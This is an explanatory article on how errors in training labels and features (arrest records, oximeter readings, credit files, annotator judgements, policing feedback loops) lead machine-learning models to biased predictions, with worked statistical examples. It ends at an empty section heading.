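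Software trained on re-arrest will tend to underestimate reoffending among the kinds of defendants common in places like Memphis, and it may learn to treat signs of where someone lives as signs of risk. It may also underestimate the risk from sex offenders relative to people who commit assault, because only about a quarter of recorded rapes led to an arrest. The features have the same problem as the label, since a count of past arrests omits offences that police did not solve. These figures also cover only crimes known to the police, and victims reported only about two in five violent crimes in 2019, according to a national survey that Fogliato and colleagues cite.

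Speeding is one of the few offences that researchers can measure without relying on the police. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) used location data from 222,838 drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft in Florida. Minority drivers were 24% to 33% more likely to get a ticket than White drivers travelling at the same speed. There was no discernible difference in how the groups drove, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025). The Becker Friedman Institute cautions that the result may not hold for other drivers or other states. It adds that insurers typically charge drivers more after a speeding ticket, so errors in police records can affect insurance prices.

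The two studies found errors in opposite directions. Arrest records for violent crimes omit a larger share of Black offenders than of others, while police ticket a larger share of minority drivers who speed. One plausible reason is that police usually learn of an assault from someone who reports it, but choose which speeding drivers to stop. A label that counts every kind of arrest combines both errors, and the net effect will depend on the mix of offences.

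### Missed diagnoses and faulty instruments

If a patient's medical record contains no diagnosis of diabetes, a doctor may have ruled it out, or nobody may have tested for it. Suppose that 10% of people in each of two groups have diabetes, and that doctors test 90% of one group but only 60% of the other. Even if the test is perfect, the records will show rates of 9% and 6%. A model trained on those records can predict a risk one third lower for the second group. If a clinic then uses the model to decide whom to test, it will miss even more cases in that group.

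Sometimes a patient does get a test, but the instrument is less accurate for people like them. A pulse oximeter shines light through the skin and estimates blood oxygen from how much light the body absorbs. Melanin also absorbs some of the light, which can distort the reading for people with darker skin. Li and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which oximeters missed low blood oxygen (β in the equation above) roughly three times as often in Black patients as in White patients.

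Choosing a different label would not help here, because doctors want to know the patient's blood oxygen itself. Li and colleagues argue that the models people are trying to build to adjust ventilators automatically could, if trained on oximeter readings, adjust the settings wrongly or too late for Black patients. This seems likely given how such models learn, but Li and colleagues did not test one, so the size of the effect is unknown.

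The evidence that oximeters can affect a diagnosis is better. People with sleep apnoea repeatedly stop breathing or breathe too little during sleep, and clinics often count a breathing event only if the oximeter shows a large enough drop in oxygen. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (Healthcare in Europe, 2026) describes a study of two large groups. The researchers identified breathing events from airflow, then checked how many came with a 4% drop in oxygen. The share was 21% lower for Black participants than for White participants in one group and 20% lower in the other. The researchers found no comparable gap when they used changes in heart rate instead of oxygen.

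This comparison alone can't show whether the oximeters missed drops in oxygen or oxygen fell less in Black participants. For the oximeters to miss drops, their error would have to change as oxygen fell, because an oximeter that always read two points too high would still show the right drop. But the oxygen-based scores do seem to have missed something important, because among Black participants in both groups they had no significant association with later heart problems or death, while the heart-rate score was associated with them. A model trained with the oxygen-based scores as labels would learn to underestimate the severity of sleep apnoea in Black patients.

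The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended in 2013 that manufacturers test oximeters on people with a range of skin tones, but did not require it. Sleep Review reports a study of the summaries that the FDA publishes when it clears a device. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 included a term for race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the recommendation. This is a rough measure of compliance, because some manufacturers may have run tests that the summaries do not mention.

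The FDA issued a safety warning about pulse oximeters in 2021 and proposed new guidance in January 2025, according to its *Pulse Oximeters*. In the draft, the agency asks manufacturers to test more people and to assess skin tone both by eye and with a measured colour value. The FDA said devices that perform equally well across skin tones could carry a prominent statement on the label. It also wants manufacturers to check oximeters it has already cleared, MedTech Dive reported. The guidance excludes general wellness products, according to Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare*.

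None of this is binding, and the 2013 guidance remains in place until the FDA finalises the draft. The agency put finalising it among its second-tier priorities for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). Hospital databases will therefore keep collecting readings from older devices, and a developer who trains a model on them usually won't know which patients' readings are too high.

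### Thin credit files

Records can be right on average for two groups but much noisier for one of them, unlike arrest records and oximeter readings, which can be wrong in a consistent direction. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied this problem in American credit scores, which lenders use to judge how likely an applicant is to default. They linked credit reports on 50 million people to data on their mortgages, homes and social characteristics.

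A widely used score predicted later defaults 7% to 9% less well for minority or low-income mortgage applicants than for others, as measured by AUC. AUC is the chance that a score rates a randomly chosen person who defaults as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repays. The share of variation that the score explains was 16% to 18% lower for the minority or low-income applicants.

Blattner and Nelson found that the contents of the files mattered more to the gap than the formula behind the score. The formula might have suited the majority better, especially as lenders generally may not use race as an input, so Blattner and Nelson trained a separate model for each group and also tried giving the groups different weights in training. Neither change narrowed the gap much, even with machine-learning models that used hundreds of features. Differences in the files, such as fewer loans, shorter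 histories, less varied accounts and past defaults, explained about half of the gap. The rest was mainly among people with no recorded default. Blattner and Nelson attribute it partly to differences in how defaults are reported and partly to real differences in how predictable default is, which better records would not remove.

Noise is costly for good applicants because a sensible lender gives less weight to a noisy score. Blattner and Nelson assume that both true default risk and the noise in the score follow normal distributions. In a simplified version with only one score, the lender's best estimate of an applicant's creditworthiness is

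estimate = average + K × (score − average), with K = V / (V + N),

where V is the variance of true creditworthiness and N is the variance of the noise. They estimate that the noise has a standard deviation 2.2 times as high for minority applicants. Suppose that for other applicants it is half the standard deviation of true creditworthiness. K is then 0.80 for them and 0.45 for minority applicants. If both groups have the same average, someone who scores 50 points above it counts as 40 points above in one group and only 23 in the other. People with below-average scores benefit from the noise, but a lender that accepts only applicants who are clearly above average will refuse them anyway.

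Blattner and Nelson use a fuller model of the mortgage market to estimate that equally precise scores would cut the gap in approval rates by about half. Almost half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would correct economically inefficient refusals. The simulation holds the rest of the market fixed, but its results suggest that much of the disparity would persist even if lenders used the existing files without prejudice. The disparity could also last a long time, because people who cannot get credit have little chance to build a fuller file.

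### People who were refused and people who were treated

Decisions about loans and bail produce selective labels, as ordinary tax audits do. Child welfare investigations can too, because an agency may learn whether a child needed foster care only if it investigated the family. The missing outcomes would do little harm if the decisions had been random.

Lenders and judges choose carefully whom to approve or release, so the data contain few examples of the people they usually turn down. Their reasons may also be missing from the data. Suppose a judge tends to release defendants with long criminal records only if their families come to court in support. The released defendants may then be less likely to reoffend than the ones in jail, even though both groups look the same in the data. A model trained on the released defendants would underestimate the risk for the others, and collecting more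 cases from the same judge would not reveal the mistake.

To learn about outcomes that ordinary decisions leave unrecorded, researchers need other evidence, such as the tax agency's random audits. Blattner and Nelson had no random loans, so they checked whether rejected mortgage applicants defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. Among people who got mortgages, defaults on other debts were highly correlated with mortgage defaults. They also used the fact that banks lend more just before regulators examine how well they serve their local communities. The bank would normally have narrowly rejected these extra borrowers, so their repayments indicate how likely borderline applicants are to repay. This method provides much less evidence about applicants whom a bank would never consider.

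When the decision is to help someone, the outcome is known, but the help may have changed it. For example, a hospital might have two groups of patients. The first group has a 40% risk of a medical emergency without a care programme and a 10% risk with it. The hospital enrolled two thirds of this group in the past, so the records show emergencies for 20% of them. The second group has a 25% risk and was never enrolled. Although every label is correct, a model trained on these records ranks the second group as more urgent, when the first has a higher risk without the programme and would benefit greatly from it. Guerdan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such models underestimate the risk for the high-risk people who respond best to help.

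Treatment can also change how accurate the labels are. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of a patient who has a heart attack that nobody diagnoses. If the same patient had been in a care programme, the programme would have prevented the heart attack, but doctors would have wrongly diagnosed one. The patient's record would contain a false negative without the programme and a false positive with it.

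Guerdan and colleagues also re-analysed the spending label from the hospital programme described earlier. Among patients outside the programme, the label wrongly indicated high medical need in 37% of those without it and missed 39% of those with it. Among enrolled patients, the figures were 64% and 13%. They suggest that enrolled patients got closer supervision, which raised their costs. This is plausible, but the hospital had used predicted costs to choose patients for the programme, so enrolled patients would probably have had high costs anyway. Either way, a single error rate for all patients would be wrong for those in the programme.

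### How patrols and crime records reinforce each other

If a model's predictions determine which new outcomes people observe, its mistakes can feed back into its training data. The best-known example is predictive policing. Software such as PredPol, which police in Los Angeles and other cities have used, uses past incidents to estimate where crime is likely. Police patrol those areas, and the crimes they discover there become new training data. Content feeds can have the same problem, since people can click only on what a feed shows them.

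Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this loop as an urn of coloured balls, with one police officer and two districts, A and B. The urn has a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each one in B. Each day, the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. The officer's chance of discovering a crime on patrol is the same in both districts. When the officer discovers one, they add a ball of that district's colour.

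Suppose the urn starts with one ball of each colour, and the officer discovers the first crime in A. There are now two red balls and one black, so the chance of patrolling A rises from a half to two thirds. After another discovery in A, it rises to three quarters. B has just as much crime, but the officer records none of it while patrolling A.

In the long run, the share of patrols in A settles at a value drawn at random from a Beta(r, b) distribution, where r and b are the starting numbers of red and black balls. The actual crime rate does not affect this distribution. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, so the officer is as likely to end up spending 90% of the time in A as 50%. With 60 red balls and 40 black, the share will probably settle within ten percentage points of 60%. A longer crime history makes the bias worse, because more starting balls keep the split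 closer to the original imbalance.

If crime rates differ, the urn model exaggerates the difference. Suppose officers discover a crime on 10% of visits to area A and 11% of visits to area B. A fair split, in proportion to these rates, would send 52% of patrols to B. But the model allocates patrols in proportion to recorded crimes, and B's share of new records is always slightly higher than its share of existing ones, so its share of patrols keeps growing towards 100%. With a gap this small, the basic model would typically need billions of recorded crimes before B got even 90% of patrols. The process is faster if the system discards old records, as PredPol does.

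Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations with data on drug crime in Oakland, California. They compared the two districts with the most recorded incidents (609 and 379). Based on estimated drug use, the first should have received 56.7% of patrols. When the urn model used only crimes that officers discovered and gradually dropped old records, the first district ended up with every patrol.

Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because people can report a crime wherever the police are. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the study's formula implies that the first Oakland district gets about 60% of patrols, close to the correct share. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere. PredPol itself was less stable in the simulations and seemed to remain vulnerable to the loop even with many reported crimes.

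The proposed correction is to discard some discovered crimes before they reach the software. If police spend 90% of their time in A and 10% in B, the system ignores 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those in B. If the two districts have equal crime rates, the same number of records remains from each (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9). Crimes reported by residents are not filtered. In the simulations, the corrected urn moved towards the true crime rates, and PredPol's predictions fluctuated around them. But the correction adjusts only for how often police visit a district. It assumes they discover crime at the true rate once there, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it may fail otherwise.

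The evidence for the loop comes from mathematical analysis and simulation. Ensign and colleagues say that existing systems have been "empirically shown" to be vulnerable, but the work they cite, by Lum and Isaac, is a simulation of PredPol in Oakland. Neither study followed patrols and crime records in a city that was using the software. The simulations show that the loop can happen under realistic conditions, but they don't measure how strong it has been in practice.

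The strength of the loop probably depends on the type of crime. The loop requires extra patrols to produce extra records, which is likely for drug offences and speeding, which police find by looking for them, but less clear for violence. Fogliato and colleagues found that police agencies with larger shares of Black offenders tended to have slightly more officers per resident, yet they made arrests for a smaller share of simple assaults.

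## How human labelling introduces systematic error

Some training data, such as arrest records, diagnoses and credit files, is a by-product of other work. For many other tasks, no such records exist. No institution routinely notes which social media posts are insulting or which pixels of a photograph belong to a mole, so developers pay people, known as annotators, to label each item. Labelling is also a form of measurement, and the result depends on the annotator's knowledge and habits, the wording of the instructions, the software and how much context the annotator can see, as well as on the item itself.

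### A statistical model of labelling

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a model that psychologists and survey researchers use for test scores and questionnaire answers. If annotator i labels item j on occasion t, then

label = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt.

Here μ_j is the true label, and the other terms are errors. β_j comes from the item. For example, "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" doesn't make clear whether the bird or the cage can talk, and even careful annotators may misread it. ρ_i comes from the annotator's stable tendencies. Someone without medical knowledge may wrongly reject the claim that vitamin D deficiency can lead to fractures, however often they see it. σ_ijt is a passing slip, perhaps because the annotator is tired. When the labels are categories instead of numbers, the sum determines the probability of a correct label.

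Chew and colleagues tested the model on a task in which annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four people labelled 500 sentence pairs and explained each label in writing. Two months later, the same four judged whether each explanation made sense, without knowing who had written it. The label whose explanations received the most approval was treated as the true one. The researchers then used mixed-effects logistic regression to predict whether a label was wrong, with a separate adjustment to the odds for each item and each annotator. The more the adjustments vary across items or annotators, the more that source of error matters.

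Label errors depended most on the sentence pair. A pair one standard deviation harder than average had about twice the odds of a wrong label, while an annotator one standard deviation more error-prone than average had about 35% higher odds of giving one. The odds were about nine times as high for ambiguous pairs as for other pairs, but this comparison is partly circular because a pair counted as ambiguous if the annotators had accepted more than one label for it. The estimate for passing slips is weak because no annotator labelled the same pair twice, and the two "occasions" in the data are two ways of scoring the same label.

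The study had no outside source for the true labels. If all four annotators made the same mistake about a sentence pair, the analysis would count their answer as correct.

### Why voting leaves shared errors in place

Developers often collect several labels for each item and keep the average or the majority. In the model above, the average of many labels is μ_j + β_j plus the average of the annotators' tendencies and slips. The slips cancel out as the number of annotators grows, but the tendencies cancel only if strict and lenient annotators balance each other. β_j remains because every label of that item contains it.

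With yes/no labels, majority voting can even make a shared error more common. Suppose annotators work independently, and each has a 20% chance of mislabelling an ordinary post but a 60% chance of mislabelling one in a dialect they don't know. The table shows how often the majority would be wrong.

| Annotators per post | Ordinary post | Post in an unfamiliar dialect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
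| 3 | 10% | 65% |
| 5 | 6% | 68% |
| 25 | Under 0.1% | 85% |

A developer who checked these labels by measuring agreement between annotators could wrongly conclude that the labels were accurate, because annotators who share a misunderstanding make the same errors.

### Asking about facts and asking about rules

Annotators can share an error because they all received the same instructions. Suppose a school wants software that flags breaches of its dress code. It could ask annotators whether each outfit breaks the code, or it could ask whether the outfit has a feature that the code forbids, such as a short skirt, and let a program apply the rule. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that the two methods produce different labels, although logically they should produce the same ones.

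The researchers wrote four simple codes, for clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. Each code banned three features. For each code, they collected 2,000 images or comments. Twenty people answered factual questions about each item, and 20 others saw the code and said whether the item broke it.

The factual answers implied more violations under all four codes. For meals and dogs, the average share of annotators whose answers implied a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the share who said the rule was broken. For clothing and comments, the difference was less than 8 points. Part of the difference could arise because one mistaken "yes" to any of the three questions counted as a violation. But the people who judged the rule also had to say which features were present, and they reported 11 of the 12 features less often than the people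 who gave factual answers.

The gap remained when the researchers explained the purpose of the questions to the first group, for example by saying that the clothes were for an office or school. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation. A mistaken finding of guilt could harm someone, while a factual mistake only misdescribes a photograph.

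Models trained on the factual labels learned the harsher standard. Tested against people's direct judgments of whether the rule was broken, they were less accurate than models trained on such judgments, and they wrongly predicted violations more often under every code. Accuracy fell as much as it did when 20% to 40% of the training labels were corrupted or 50% to 95% of the data was discarded. For forum comments, better labels improved a small language model's accuracy by 5.5%, while using a larger model with the factual labels improved it by only 2.1%. Both models are small by current standards, but a stronger model might not help, because it could learn the factual labels more exactly.

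If an organisation wants software to decide cases as its staff would, the factual labels are a biased proxy for those decisions. This holds even if the factual labels are right and the people who judged whether the rule was broken were too lenient. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open which way of judging is better in general.

### Dialect and the annotator's background

The best-known evidence that labellers share errors concerns African American English, a dialect in which some ordinary expressions contain words that outsiders take as insults. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two widely used collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for toxic language. Each tweet had labels from at least three people in one collection and from five in the other. Even so, tweets that a statistical model identified as African American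 English were more likely to be labelled "offensive" in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the second (0.35).

The researchers then trained a model on each collection. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the first model flagged 46% of those in African American English and 9% of those in English more typical of White users. Among tweets not labelled abusive in the second collection, the second model flagged 26% and 4.5% respectively. The models therefore went beyond the annotators' labels and treated the dialect itself as a sign of offence. Overall accuracy did not reveal this problem, since the first model correctly classified 94% of tweets in African American English and 88% of the others, presumably because annotators had labelled most of the African American English tweets offensive.

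A correlation between dialect and labels does not prove that the labels were wrong, since tweets in one dialect might be more offensive on average. Sap and colleagues assume that they are not, but they also ran an experiment in which new annotators labelled 1,351 tweets. Without extra information, annotators said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. The figure fell to 33.1% when the instructions mentioned the dialect, and to 30.1% when annotators were told to consider the author's likely race. The tweets were the same each time, so the difference came from the instructions. The lower figures may not be the correct ones, however, because some annotators may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

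More recent work suggests that annotators' membership of the group being discussed affects their labels, but in less predictable ways. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance et al., 2025) collected six labels for each of 6,822 posts about eight groups, such as Muslims, women and Black people, with half the labels from members of the group and half from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed about 27.5% of posts. Some of this is chance, because agreement was modest overall and any two panels of three would often differ. But the direction of the disagreement depended on the group. Outsiders rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members did, and posts about Asian people as less toxic. A developer therefore could not fix both problems by making every annotator stricter or more lenient.

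Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, studied emotion labels for 875 tweets from Los Angeles. For tweets with many features of African American English, they treated the labels of three African American speakers of the dialect as correct. SpanEmo, a popular emotion model, wrongly detected anger in 60% of the non-angry tweets in this group, compared with 25% in the rest. The comparison is imperfect because each dialect tweet had labels from only one or two people, while the others had more.

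The three speakers of the dialect marked anger more often than the outsiders did, and the groups differed in which tweets they marked. Swearing influenced the outsiders' labels and the models' predictions more than it influenced the speakers' labels. For joy, anger and disgust, the models also agreed more with the outsiders than with the speakers. The outsiders' error was therefore largely in how they read particular words, and adjusting the overall rate of "angry" labels would not have corrected it.

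Broad traits such as gender or race seem to explain little by themselves about how annotators label harmful language. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed more than 205,000 labels from four datasets of such language. In two of them, no trait of the annotators had a clear effect on its own. An earlier analysis of one of the two had found such effects, probably because it did not allow for differences between individuals. That dataset has about 50 labels per person, so one strict woman's labels can be counted as 50 separate pieces of evidence that women are strict. The 2026 method allows for these differences, but it also suppresses small effects that may be real.

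Combinations of annotator and text showed clearer effects. In one dataset, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. In another, women seemed to give higher ratings to posts with slurs about prostitution. Annotators' attitudes can also matter. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators' race did not affect how they rated posts in African American English, but linked high ratings of those posts to annotators' racist beliefs.

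People who share a dialect can also disagree widely. For *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), three native speakers of each of three Arabic dialects labelled comments for sexism, with guidelines written for their dialect. In one dialect, the strictest annotator called 55.3% of the comments sexist and the most lenient 33.2%. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that, for slurs that some members of a community have reclaimed, comparing insiders with outsiders hides the disagreement among insiders.

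The problem also affects speech data. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey, reports that labels become less reliable as the cultural distance between listener and speaker grows. Replacing people with language models does not remove the problem. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models on pairs of texts with the same content, one in standard English and one in African American English, and ran each task 50 times. Such repetition averages out a model's random variation, but a developer who labels a whole dataset with one model is in effect relying on a single annotator, whose tendencies affect every label.

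### Outlines drawn on images

In image segmentation, an annotator marks which pixels belong to an object, such as a tumour or a face. The resulting outline, called a mask, can be systematically too tight or too loose. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank et al., 2026) cites earlier work that traces such errors to guidelines, annotators' experience, labelling tools and software that draws a first outline for annotators to correct. Low contrast can also lead annotators to misplace the boundary, perhaps more often with some skin tones. If annotators correct only the obvious mistakes in an automatic outline, the rest will remain in everyone's labels, and voting will not remove them.

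The study tested how a model is affected when one group's masks are worse, but it did not test these causes. In the most controlled experiment, the researchers used 30,000 photographs of faces, left the men's masks alone and shrank a chosen share of the women's. They measured accuracy as the area shared by the model's mask and the reference mask, divided by the total area the two masks cover. They calculated the accuracy gap between men and women separately against the original masks and the altered ones.

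| Share of women's masks altered | Gap against original masks | Gap against altered masks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 points | 11.4 points |
| 75% | 17.0 points | 10.0 points |

As the labels got worse, the model's real disadvantage for women tripled, but the gap a developer would see when testing against those labels shrank slightly. This is probably because, with half the masks altered, the model still drew mostly full outlines for women, which did not match the shrunken labels. With three quarters altered, it had learned to draw smaller outlines, which matched the faulty labels more often. The model's internal representations of men and women also moved further apart as the share of altered masks rose.

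It is harder to say how common such bias is in practice. Parikh and colleagues also studied photographs of skin lesions that several people had outlined, some tightly and some loosely. Before the researchers changed any labels, their audit flagged suspected errors about twice as often on darker skin (27.2%) as on lighter skin (13.9%). The audit flags labels that disagree with a model's confident predictions, so the difference may also mean that lesions on darker skin are harder to outline.

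### When there may be no single true label

A lesion has an edge even when annotators disagree about where it is, but whether a joke is offensive is a different kind of question. Many researchers who study language data argue that two people can answer it differently without either being wrong, a view known as perspectivism. On this view, a majority vote discards real information, and it is wrong to treat the minority's labels as errors.

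Chew and colleagues allow for annotators reading the same item differently by replacing the single truth μ_j in their model with μ_j + δ_ij, where δ_ij is annotator i's own stable reading of item j. They then repeated their analysis of the sentence pairs, counting a label as an error only if the person who gave it later rejected their own explanation. Under this definition, error rates varied greatly between annotators but hardly between items. Annotators were also less likely to reject their own labels for ambiguous pairs, so they often stood by answers that others disputed.

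They also propose a test of which view fits a dataset, based on who accepts whose explanations. A single truth is plausible if some items are hard for everyone and little else varies. Several truths are more plausible if acceptance depends mainly on who gave the label and on the particular pair of annotators. In their data, the variance was 1.16 for the people judging the explanations, 0.94 for items, 0.23 for pairs of annotators and 0.02 for the people who gave the labels. The researchers conclude that individual truths describe the task better, but by their own rule the result looks mixed. The large variance among judges may only mean that some of the four were more lenient than others.

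Even a clear result would not show that the disagreement was legitimate. A manager who always marks women down would probably give their applications the same marks two months later, and in the model that prejudice would count as a personal truth. Chew and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that annotators may agree consistently because they share a bad rule of thumb or had the same training.

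Whether disagreement between annotators counts as error should depend on what the label is for. If the label records a fact that doesn't depend on the annotators, such as the extent of a tumour or what the writer of a tweet felt, then at least one of two conflicting answers is wrong. Perspectivism, which treats differing labels as valid points of view, does not fit these tasks, although uncertainty about the answer may still be worth recording. Applying an organisation's rules is closer to this case. A platform can settle on one reading of its policy and train annotators to follow it. Röttger and colleagues distinguish this approach from collecting annotators' own beliefs. Labels that depart from the policy are then errors, though people may dispute the policy itself.

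Perspectivism fits best when the label is supposed to record people's reactions, such as whether they find a message offensive or a chatbot's answer good. The construct is then the spread of opinion in some population, and annotators can't be wrong about their own reactions. The dataset can still be biased if the annotators react differently from the people the model is meant to serve. In the tweet collections, the label "offensive" may accurately record what the crowdworkers thought, but it becomes biased when a platform uses it to predict how speakers of African American English would take a message from one another.

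Majority voting makes this kind of bias worse. If a group makes up 12% of the annotators and each post goes to five people at random, 53% of posts will have no annotator from the group, and its members will form a majority on only 1.4%. Keeping every label preserves the opinions that group members gave, but does not add the group's opinions to posts that none of its members labelled. Since the effect of an annotator's background depends on the text, Maurer and colleagues suggest collecting extra labels where background is likely to matter, for example by asking many women of different backgrounds about posts that contain slurs against women.

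## How a model comes to rely on the wrong features

Errors in training data affect individual predictions through the weights that a model puts on its features. In a linear model, for example, a prediction is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight, and training finds the weights that bring predictions closest to the labels. When the data contain errors, a feature unrelated to the construct can get a large weight, and a relevant feature can get much less weight than it should. Biased labels are one cause, but this can also happen when every label is correct.

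### Random error in the features

Suppose a college wants to predict applicants' final results, y, which depend only on how much they already know, x, so that y = x. The college also has a rating, g, of the school each applicant attended. The rating has a correlation of 0.5 with knowledge, but two applicants who know the same amount will do equally well whatever schools they went to. Both x and g have a variance of 1.

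With accurate records, a regression gives x a weight of 1 and g a weight of 0. If the recorded outcomes contained random errors, those weights would still be correct on average.

Random error in x does change them. The college cannot observe what applicants know. It has only their scores on an entrance test, which equal x plus random noise with a variance of 1. The best weights for the test score (w) and the school rating (v) then solve two equations:

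2w + 0.5v = 1

0.5w + v = 0.5

The numbers on the left are the variances and covariance of the two recorded features, and those on the right are each feature's covariance with y. The noise has doubled the variance of the test score. The solution is w = 0.43 and v = 0.29, so the school rating, which is irrelevant to the result, now has two thirds as much weight as the test score. Adding more noise to the test score shifts more weight to the school rating.

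| Variance of the noise in the test | Weight on the test score | Weight on the school rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| No test at all | – | 0.50 |

The last row is omitted-variable bias. Noise in a feature leads to this bias when it is so large that the feature is useless.

The shift happens because a high test score may be partly luck, and the school rating is a second clue to what the applicant knows. If the test were the only feature, its weight would be 0.5, because half the variation in test scores is noise. Adding the school rating lowers the average squared error from 0.50 to 0.43, but two applicants who know the same amount now get different predictions if they went to schools with different ratings.

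Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, worked out what happens when the second feature is membership of a group. They assumed correct labels, unlimited data and the same amount of noise for everyone. If V is the variance of the true feature within groups, N the variance of the noise and β the feature's true weight, then

weight on group membership = β × N / (V + N) × (difference between the groups' averages).

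In one of their examples, the two groups average 1 and 4 on the true feature, β and N are both 1, and V is two thirds. Group membership then gets a weight of 1.8, so two people with the same true value get predictions 1.8 apart. Leaving group membership out removes that difference, but the model then overestimates the lower group and underestimates the higher one, by averages of 0.27 and 0.55 if the lower group is twice as large. More data would not help in either case, because the missing information is about individuals.

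Khani and Liang also added noise to three real datasets, which covered crime rates in American communities, law students' grades and secondary-school pupils' grades. The weight on race or sex grew with the noise wherever the groups had different averages. It did not grow for sex among the law students, because men and women had almost the same average grades. The weight can also persist after the groups become equal. A model that ignores group membership then immediately stops favouring either group, while a model that uses it improves only gradually, as new data outnumber the old.

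Larger models can also rely on the wrong features. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) simulated models that sort cases into categories using two kinds of features. Core features reflected the correct category, while spurious features reflected another attribute, which matched the category in 90% of the training cases. The core features were much noisier, with a variance of 100, compared with 1 for the spurious features. Large models relied on the spurious features and did badly on cases where the attribute did not match the category. Increasing the model's size improved its average accuracy but reduced its accuracy for the group it already served worst, so a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the larger model.

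### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

Systematic error in the labels changes the weights more directly. In linear regression, a feature's weight for predicting the label Y' equals its weight for predicting the construct Y plus its weight for predicting the error, Y' − Y. Mikhaeil and colleagues prove a version of this result. A feature that is useless for predicting the construct therefore still gets weight if it helps predict the error.

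Developers often give a model every feature they have, expecting useful ones to improve its predictions and useless ones to get a weight near zero. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues call this the "kitchen sink" approach. They prove that it works when the labels are correct or when the errors in them are independent of the features. If the errors depend on the features, an extra feature can improve predictions of the label but worsen predictions of the construct the label is meant to measure.

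Their theorem compares two models trained on the proxy Y'. The simple model uses the features X and predicts P₁ = E[Y'|X]. The complex model also uses Z and predicts P₂ = E[Y'|X, Z]. The difference between their average squared errors, measured against the construct, is

E[(P₂ − Y)²] − E[(P₁ − Y)²] = (E[Var(Y'|X)] − E[Var(Y'|X, Z)]) − 2E[Cov(P₂, Y|X)].

If the result is positive, adding Z does harm. The term in brackets is the amount by which Z improves predictions of the proxy, and it is never negative. The covariance measures whether, among cases with the same X, the complex model gives higher predictions to those with higher values of the construct. Adding Z therefore helps only if this covariance is large enough to outweigh the term in brackets.

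Zanger-Tishler and colleagues use the theorem to derive a simpler condition for a single feature Z that enters the complex model linearly. Leaving Z out will improve predictions of the construct if, among cases with the same X, Z's correlation with the construct is zero or has the opposite sign from its correlation with the proxy.

The condition guarantees that a feature does harm, but a feature that fails it is not necessarily safe. Let c be the weight that the complex model gives Z, and d the weight that Z would get if the label were Y. The right-hand side of the theorem then becomes

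c × (c − 2d) × E[Var(Z|X)].

For a positive c, this is negative only if d is more than half of c. Including a feature is therefore worthwhile only if the weight it should have is more than half the weight it gets.

### A worked example with arrests

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate the theorem with arrests and policing. In a simplified version of their example, B0 is a person's past offending, B1 is their future offending, and Z is the level of policing where they live. Policing is independent of offending. Past and future arrests, A0 and A1, depend equally on offending and on policing:

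B1 = 0.4 × B0 + noise

A0 = 0.4 × B0 + 0.4 × Z + noise

A1 = 0.4 × B1 + 0.4 × Z + noise

Every variable has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A developer who wants to predict B1 has only arrest records and the level of policing, so trains a model to predict A1. The table gives the weights and errors that follow from the covariance formulas of Zanger-Tishler and colleagues. Error is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error.

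| Model | Weight on past arrests | Weight on policing | Error on future arrests | Error on future offending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts arrests from past arrests | 0.22 | – | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Predicts arrests from past arrests and policing | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 1.07 |
| Predicts offending from past arrests and policing | 0.19 | −0.08 | – | 0.98 |

Adding the level of policing improves predictions of arrests but worsens predictions of offending. The larger model's error in predicting offending is above 1.00, the error from predicting the average for everyone. Adding policing also takes most of the weight away from past arrests, the only feature that contains any information about what the person did.

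The correct weight on policing is slightly negative, although policing has no effect on offending. If two people have three arrests each, the one from an area that police seldom visit probably committed more offences than the one from a heavily policed area, and is therefore more likely to offend again. A model trained on arrests gives policing a positive weight instead, because the person from the heavily policed area is more likely to be arrested again.

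Police may concentrate on areas where people offend more. If policing and offending have correlation r, and the other parameters stay the same, the study's formulas imply that the sign condition holds only while r is below about 0.09, but that adding the level of policing still does harm until r reaches about 0.38. A developer would have to believe that policing tracks offending fairly closely before including the level of policing in this model.

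### Tests on arrest, health and diabetes data

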